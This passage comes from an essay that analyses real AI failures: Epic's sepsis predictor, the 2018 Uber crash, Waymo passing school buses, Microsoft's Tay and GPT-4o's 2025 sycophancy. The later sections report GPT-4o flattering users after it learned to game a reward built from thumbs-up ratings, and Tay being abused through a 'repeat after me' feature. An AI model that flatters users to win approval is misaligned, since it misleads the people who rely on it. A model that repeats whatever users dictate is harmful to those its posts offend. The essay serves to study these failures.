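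Leakage explains only part of the fall, because the record also contains less data earlier in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the criteria to the first order, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the shortage of data lowered both AUCs equally, it accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.15 fall for Epic's model, and that model's reliance on clinicians' orders accounts for the other 0.06.

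The method may also make the lowest figures slightly too low. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score before the cut-off to represent each stay. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, but half of those with sepsis had met the criteria within 5 hours, so they had less time to receive a high score. The AUC of 0.47 is therefore good evidence that the model did not help, though only weak evidence that it ranked patients backwards. It did no better than a much simpler model under the same test.

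### The switch-off in April 2020

The model failed again when the pandemic began, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In April 2020 it was raising spurious alerts at the University of Michigan Hospital, and the committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI deactivated it. They give two explanations, that the pandemic changed the patients' characteristics and that it "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Before the pandemic, a hospital patient with a fever was fairly likely to have a bacterial infection, but by April many had COVID-19 instead. The account is first-hand, since one of the writers chaired the committee, but it gives no figures.

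Other hospitals had similar trouble. Sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals in four health systems after the pandemic began, according to a later study described in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts rose even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients.

The model's weights were the same in April as in January, so the new problem arose in the performance phase. The pandemic cannot explain the poor AUC of 0.63, because the hospital stays in that study date from 2018 and 2019. Michigan had resumed using the original model for alerts by the time it installed a replacement in late 2024.

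### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. Write x for what the model can see about a patient and y for whether the patient has sepsis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and one can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability that a patient with given inputs has sepsis, and P(x | y) is the probability of those inputs given whether the patient has sepsis.

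- In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change but P(y | x) stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues mention a city hospital that takes over rural practices and starts to see a different mix of patients.
- In label shift, the frequency of the outcome P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. A hospital that starts treating more cancer patients may see more sepsis, though each case looks much as it did before.
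- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, and a change in the outcome's frequency cannot account for it. The fevers of April 2020 are an example.

A made-up hospital with 1,000 patients shows how these differ. At first, 100 patients have a fever. Thirty of them have bacterial sepsis, as do 36 of the 900 without a fever. A crude model raises an alert for every patient with a fever.

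| Situation | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Covariate shift: twice as many fevers, with the same risk of sepsis for each | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Label shift: twice as much sepsis, with the same signs | 125 | 60 | 48% |
| Concept shift: 100 patients with viral fevers replace 100 without fever or sepsis | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The number of alerts doubles under both covariate and concept shift, but the alerts become less reliable only under concept shift. A hospital therefore has to find out which flagged patients had sepsis to tell the two apart, since counting alerts isn't enough.

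The kind of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If they include the result of a reliable COVID-19 test, the risk of bacterial sepsis for a feverish patient with a positive test may stay the same as such patients become more common, and the pandemic then counts as covariate shift. If they include only the fever, it counts as concept shift. This may be why Finlayson and colleagues could describe the pandemic as both a change in the patients and a change in what a fever meant.

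There is also some evidence that the model's ranking of patients did not get much worse. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. If the ranking did hold up, a higher threshold might have kept the number of alerts down. But the model had ranked patients poorly before the pandemic too, so it would still have been of little use.

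Epic could have foreseen covariate and label shift between hospitals, because it developed the model on three health systems and sold it to hundreds of hospitals, whose patients were bound to differ in age, illness and rate of sepsis. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals examined the effect of such differences and found that the model's ability to predict sepsis depended on hospital factors (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Hospitals can also foresee some concept shifts. Finlayson and colleagues note that payment rules for sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses. For a model trained on billing codes, such a rule changes which patients count as having sepsis, and hospitals usually know about new payment rules in advance.

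Nobody could have told Epic when the pandemic would come, but influenza also causes fevers without bacterial sepsis every winter, so a hospital could have prepared for a larger version of the same problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend watching for seasonal patterns and new diseases, and making it easy for clinicians to report alerts that seem wrong.

### Training, settings or monitoring

People who blame the training object mainly to its use of billing codes and antibiotics. A critic quoted by MedCity News (2021) said the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". If that is right, the billing code was a proxy objective, and the model learned a correlated function in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's sense. Epic had also decided to use antibiotics as an input before any hospital installed the model.

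Epic blamed the researchers' setup, saying that they had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model and that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses on the ward fewer false alarms. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about alerts, but not to the complaint about the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. A hospital could not improve the ranking by tuning the original model's weights, which were fixed, but it could make sure that its records fed the right data into the model.

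An experiment at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provides better evidence for Epic's side. Its researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care in which both doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts. According to MetroHealth, patients in the alert group got antibiotics significantly faster and had more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, objected that other studies had assessed the score in isolation, which was not how a hospital would use it. So even a mediocre model can help if its alerts reach people who act on them. The benefit may depend on the setting, however. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

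A third group blames the lack of checks. Researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente called for independent testing before hospitals adopt such models widely, in an editorial published with the 2021 study and summarised by Fierce Healthcare. Wong and colleagues described their study as the first independent validation of the model, and it appeared three years after the model's release. Monitoring worked at Michigan in April 2020, when the committee noticed the false alarms and acted. But monitoring can only reveal that a model has a problem, so it would not have corrected the billing codes.

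These explanations are compatible, and each needs a different test. To measure how much the billing codes mattered, researchers could score the same predictions against both billing codes and clinical criteria. To test the settings, they could keep the model the same and randomly vary the threshold or who receives the alerts, as the MetroHealth trial partly did. To test the training, they could run a differently trained model alongside the old one on the same patients, as four health systems were able to do when Epic replaced the model.

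### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. It also let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading health organisations had helped choose the definition.

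*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at Michigan, MetroHealth and health systems in Oregon and Georgia. Singh and Tarabichi, who had been on different sides in 2021, both co-wrote the paper. Version 2 controlled the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Depending on the health system, version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

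Both versions scored the same patients in the same months, so a change in patients or hospital cannot explain why version 2 did better. This supports the view that the way Epic built version 1 was at fault. The comparison does not show which part of the process was responsible, because Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the place of training all at once. Version 1's performance also depended on the hospital. With identical weights, it was nearly useless at one health system and at another performed as well as Epic had claimed.

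False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis. At Michigan the figure was about 19%, roughly the same as in the 2021 study, but the model now catches 60% of cases instead of 33%. To catch 60%, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour in hospital before a standard blood count was ready, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

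Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Under three standard definitions, 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 of the encounters involved sepsis, and the AUCs were 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. The third definition was Sepsis-3, on which the hospital had trained the model. Under that definition, the AUC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can rank most of these people correctly just by giving low scores to those who are not very ill, so the overall AUC overstates how well it identifies sepsis among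 sicker patients.

Sepsis-3 also brings back part of the leakage problem, this time through the outcome. In these studies, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 study therefore excluded patients whose sepsis was never treated, for whom a warning would have been most useful. An alert could also appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a case. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals installed version 2, which suggests that this did not happen often.

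The definition may also set the target too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the 2026 study, version 2 typically alerted 2 to 10 hours before patients met that definition, so at some hospitals a doctor who waited for the alert would have started treatment later than the time these clinicians chose.

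In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of its sepsis model, and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

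## The 2018 Uber crash: several causes in one death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Several problems came together within six seconds, unlike the sepsis model's two problems, which researchers could study separately because they appeared at different times.

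The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame. Its investigators did not name Herzberg, but KPBS (2019) did when it reported their findings.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software did all the driving on a fixed loop of 11.2 miles. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

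### From first detection to impact

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was assigned the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" was assigned no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

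Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is 20 feet from the car's lane and half a second later is 17.5 feet from it. These two positions give a speed of 5 feet per second, so she will reach the lane in another 3.5 seconds. If the software changes her label and stops using the first position, it has only one position and cannot calculate her speed.

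This happened repeatedly in Tempe:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's speed and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 44 mph; radar makes the first detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | No response |
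| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 44 mph; plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 43 mph; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 40.5 mph; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
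| 0.02 | – | – | 39 mph; the operator turns the wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the delay, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

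After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. She first braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

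### Which causes belong to which phase

The phases given here are inferences, because the NTSB did not sort the causes into learning and performance failures. It examined whether some changes would have prevented the crash, but the effect of others can only be estimated from its record of speeds and distances.

The wrong labels are the most likely learning-phase fault, but the NTSB does not explain how Uber trained the classifier. Its report gives two accounts of the mistake. One passage attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. According to another, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict their path from their movement, as long as their label stayed the same. On this second account, the classifier failed to recognise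 Herzberg, and a separate rule made no allowance for where she was crossing.

Correct labels alone would probably have saved the pedestrian. A car moving at speed v needs a deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and moving at 20 metres per second 3.9 seconds before the impact, so it could have stopped by braking at about 2.7 m/s², well within Uber's limit of 7 m/s².

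The rules about goals and earlier positions belong to neither phase. They appear to be ordinary code that engineers finished before the drive, not a product of training. Keeping the earlier positions may not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the label had just stayed the same, so the software used the object's recent history. It still predicted travel along the left lane both times, because it combined that history with the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle. A longer record of sideways movement might have outweighed the goal, but the NTSB did not test this change by itself.

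The braking delay was also a design decision, and removing it alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², which was physically possible on that road but more than Uber's software allowed. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By this rough calculation, a car that began braking at once within Uber's limits would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If its braking could have increased as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

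Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies thought the systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Switching Volvo's systems off was part of how Uber configured the car to run, so it belongs to the performance phase if it belongs to either.

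Leaving Volvo's system on might well have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The car could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was going. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

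The operator's inattention is a performance-phase cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automation. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records didn't show this. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash happened.

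The NTSB also blamed automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed this loop 73 times with the software driving. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving the software can make the operator a less reliable safeguard.

Uber's safety management contributed too, according to the NTSB. The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras, although between April 2017 and February 2018 such checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. These failings belong to neither phase, since they affected how Uber designed, tested and supervised the whole system. A second employee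 might have noticed Herzberg first or stopped the operator from watching television, but the NTSB did not estimate how likely that was.

Several of these changes could each have prevented the death alone, so responsibility cannot be divided among the causes in shares that add up to 100%.

### A test on a public road

Even the phase of the crash is disputable. The trained software was driving a real car among real people, which fits the performance phase. But the drive was also part of development, because Uber's Tempe centre existed to test the software and collect data for improving it. At the time, its cars carried no passengers when driving themselves.

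Scott and Yampolskiy assigned the crash to the testing stage and called it negligent, meaning that someone could have foreseen it, and preventable with some difficulty. Herzberg did die during testing, but their scheme is supposed to record the stage at which a failure was introduced. The rule that discarded earlier positions came from the software's design. The testing label better fits the decision to use only one operator, which did come from that stage.

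Their explanation of the crash, published before the NTSB's report, also needs correcting. They wrote that the car had classified a pedestrian as a false positive because reacting to too many false alarms made the ride jerky. Uber did introduce the braking delay because it was concerned about false alarms. But the software tracked Herzberg until the impact, under a series of wrong labels, rather than dismissing her as a false alarm.

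The spam filter's case depended on where the system was supposed to work, and Uber had stated this for its cars. They could drive on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather, and the crash happened within all of these limits. That counts against treating a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as an unforeseeable case. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers. Uber also trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing the road, a case its software did not handle properly. Since Uber both built and operated the system, calling the crash a failure of development or of use does not shift responsibility to anyone else.

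### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose definition of failure Scott and Yampolskiy use, is a leading advocate of a different approach, which attributes accidents to inadequate control of a whole system, including its machines, operators, managers and regulators. An investigator should therefore ask why the controls did not keep the system within safe limits, instead of looking for one broken part. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified.

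Much of the evidence from Tempe supports this view. The car had no relevant mechanical defect, and its driving system reported no sensor failures. The braking delay worked as designed. Uber could defend the delay on the assumption that an attentive operator would take over, but it had done little to make sure the operator was attentive. Arizona did not require Uber to explain its safety precautions before testing with an operator in the car. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

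The NTSB partly shared this approach. It traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Of its six recommendations, four asked federal and state authorities to strengthen their oversight, one asked an association of motor vehicle officials to inform the states about the crash, and one asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None concerned the classifier, the tracking rules or the brakes. But the NTSB named one person's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

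Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable. Under Leveson's definition, which Scott and Yampolskiy quote, a predictable crash can still be an accident, because an accident is unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected".

A common-sense reply to the systems view is that investigators still need to know which part to repair. "Inadequate control" describes almost any accident in hindsight, and an engineer cannot learn from it which line of code to change. The NTSB could concentrate its recommendations on management and oversight partly because Uber had already made specific repairs. Uber had changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after relabeling it and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It had also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision,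 and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on.

Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that technical repairs could have prevented her death, but it does not show which repair was responsible, because the new version included several changes.

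Both approaches are needed because they address different problems. Better tracking would probably have helped Herzberg, but it would not have made operators pay attention or managers look for the next fault. Better management could have led Uber to find the tracking fault earlier, but an engineer would still have had to fix it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to find the right repair when the cause is not publicly known. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing to let children on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October.

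Waymo had updated its software by 17 November and announced a voluntary recall in December (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), and the remedy was the software update. Waymo said that it had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour around school buses, but it is unclear from press coverage whether the company retrained a model, changed a hand-written rule or did both.

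Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo said that none had involved a collision and that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. These figures do not give a reliable error rate, because the violations come from two school districts and the encounters from the whole country.

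The NTSB began its own investigation in January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the agency's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

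The assistant's wrong answer is a performance-phase cause. But the car needed help with a bus that was displaying all its signals, so what its software had learned, or the rules for using it, may also have been at fault. As in Tempe, the system relied on a person to catch a mistake, and that person missed it. Retraining the software might make the car ask for help less often, but it would not correct an assistant's wrong answer.

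In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the defect could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents took place before March, or if some did not lead to a citation.

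There is still little public evidence about the cause. The cars often slowed or stopped first, which suggests that they had detected the bus and then wrongly decided that they could go. Waymo had also discussed collecting data on light patterns with the Austin district in December, which suggests that it suspected a problem in recognising the signals. Neither clue shows whether training was at fault. NHTSA has described what the cars did wrong, but its new inquiry is partly meant to "identify the causes" of the incidents that followed the update, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

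## Tay, GPT-4o and Grok: chatbots altered after release

Press coverage of Waymo's recall did not make clear whether the company had retrained a model or rewritten a rule. The same uncertainty is more common with chatbots, because companies keep changing them after release. A company can adjust a chatbot's weights, rewrite its standing instructions or alter the software that supplies it with text, but users see only that the answers have changed. Microsoft's Tay in 2016, OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 and xAI's Grok in May and July 2025 all misbehaved soon after a release or an update. Users contributed to most of these failures, but what they wrote or clicked reached the chatbots in different ways.

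### What Tay learned from its users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and on 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while testing it, as Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* recounts, and shut it down after it posted messages about drugs.

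The usual explanation is that Tay learned to be racist from the people who talked to it. The day after its release, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". A year later, Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) stated as fact that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Scott and Yampolskiy likewise wrote that Microsoft had deployed Tay to learn from other Twitter users.

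The evidence for this is weak. Tay's website claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and that this would make the experience more personal, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. This advertising line fits more than one design. Tay might have saved notes about each user, or Microsoft might have been retraining a shared model on everyone's messages. The promise of a personal experience suggests that Tay saved notes, and notes about one user would not have affected what it wrote to another.

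Some of the offensive messages required no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that Microsoft traced the problem to a feature that let anyone make Tay post a message by tweeting it with the words "repeat after me". A program can do this with one hand-written rule. Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", a description that fits an abused feature at least as well as a corrupted model.

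eWeek reported that Tay went from parroting users to generating offensive messages of its own, so repetition does not explain everything. But a chatbot can produce such messages without having been changed by earlier users, either because similar language was in its original training data or because the current user has just steered the conversation that way. Microsoft could have tested whether earlier users had changed Tay by putting the same questions, from a new account, to the version it released and the version it took offline. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

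The messages Tay repeated belong to the performance phase, because people misused a feature that worked as designed. If Tay also retrained itself on Twitter, its learning and performance phases both spanned the roughly sixteen hours it was online, and assigning its other messages to one phase would be meaningless. Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix covers this case under problems that arise independently after deployment, but the two-phase division of 2016 has no category for it.

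Scott and Yampolskiy assigned Tay to the concept or design stage, which avoided the question of when it learned. They also classed the failure as accidental, meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard to accept for the messages Tay repeated after users dictated them. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, and a public account that posts whatever strangers dictate is an obvious target.

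### Ratings that became a reward

The case of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, is much better documented. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April and soon found that the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

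According to the longer account, OpenAI starts such an update with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

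OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from the buttons gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the buttons make up a share q of the total reward, the two answers earn:

- honest: 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.8 − 0.3q
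- flattering: 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q = 0.6 + 0.3q

The flattering answer earns more once q, the share of the reward from signals that favor flattery, is above one third. If the buttons make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer still earns more. If OpenAI also adds a second such signal with a 20% share, the total reaches 40% and the flattering answer earns more, although neither signal would have been enough alone. This would fit OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial but that the changes may have tipped the balance in combination. However, the other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not explain how they would have contributed.

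In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click on one of ChatGPT's feedback buttons records what a user thinks just after reading an answer. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can reward an encouraging reply at once, but will not know for months whether the advice was good. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. With ChatGPT's buttons, the person who wrote the prompt always judges the answer. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks this arrangement probably leads to sycophancy.

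### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and a few said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the update.

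The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because one of its measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn favourable clicks. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on this measure for the same reason it did well in training. The test could show that users approved of the answers, but not whether the answers deserved approval. The pooled test of the pneumonia network had the same weakness.

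OpenAI's Model Spec, which states how its models are meant to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests an update had to pass measured it. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results are good.

A general test might still miss the problem, since sycophancy is much more common on some subjects than others. Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, which used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test made up mostly of mathematics and programming questions would include few of the conversations where sycophancy is most common.

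### A new prompt, then the old weights

OpenAI watched the GPT-4o update for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, because that could be done quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

The quick repair caused some confusion about the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI later confirmed that the system prompt's instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone was not to blame, and other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer than the sycophancy. But people could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem by removing that instruction. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects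 and had "found an antidote". Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the repair, and found the "vibe" instruction in the old one and an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery in the new one.

An instruction can offset a tendency that comes from the weights, so a new prompt that fixes the behavior does not prove that the old prompt caused it. The rollback is better evidence because it restored weights that people had used for some time without this problem. It supports OpenAI's view that the update caused the sycophancy. But it reversed every change in the update at once, so the importance of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback remains OpenAI's informed guess.

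GPT-4o's sycophancy is a learning-phase failure by the usual standard. The buttons supplied a proxy objective, much as the bicycle's reward for progress did, and the model learned to satisfy it. Unusually, the proxy came from the performance phase of earlier versions, when people used ChatGPT for their own purposes and clicked the buttons on its answers. Those clicks could change the weights only through a training run and a release, both of which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI therefore had a chance to catch the fault before release, but missed it. It also had an earlier version to go back to, which Tay's developers may not have had if Tay really was retraining itself.

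### Learning without changing the weights

The repair on Sunday night worked because a language model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The weights w determine how probable each answer y is, given all the text c that the model receives:

P_w(y | c)

The text c includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and anything other software adds, such as notes about the user or pages from a web search. Training changes w. During use, w stays the same and c changes with every message.

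Suppose a user pastes in six film reviews, labels the favourable ones "blue" and the unfavourable ones "green", and adds a seventh without a label. A capable model will usually give the seventh the right colour, although nobody trained it to label reviews with colours. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a new conversation without the six examples, the same model would be unlikely to answer with a colour.

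The example is harmless, but any other text in c can affect the model in the same way. If a user's earlier messages are abusive, or a retrieved web page is, the model may continue in that manner. How long the effect lasts depends on where the text is kept:

| What changes | Who gets different answers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everyone who uses that version | Restore earlier weights or train again |
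| System prompt | Everyone who uses that product | Edit the prompt |
| Saved memory about a user | That user, in later conversations too | Delete the memory |
| The current conversation | The people in that conversation | Start a new one |
| Web pages or posts that the software retrieves | Anyone whose question leads to them | Filter them out, or instruct the model to disregard them |

Saved memory makes an in-context change last almost as long as one made by training, though only for one user. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Lambert notes that such effects are very hard to test, since a developer would have to invent users with realistic histories and try the model on each.

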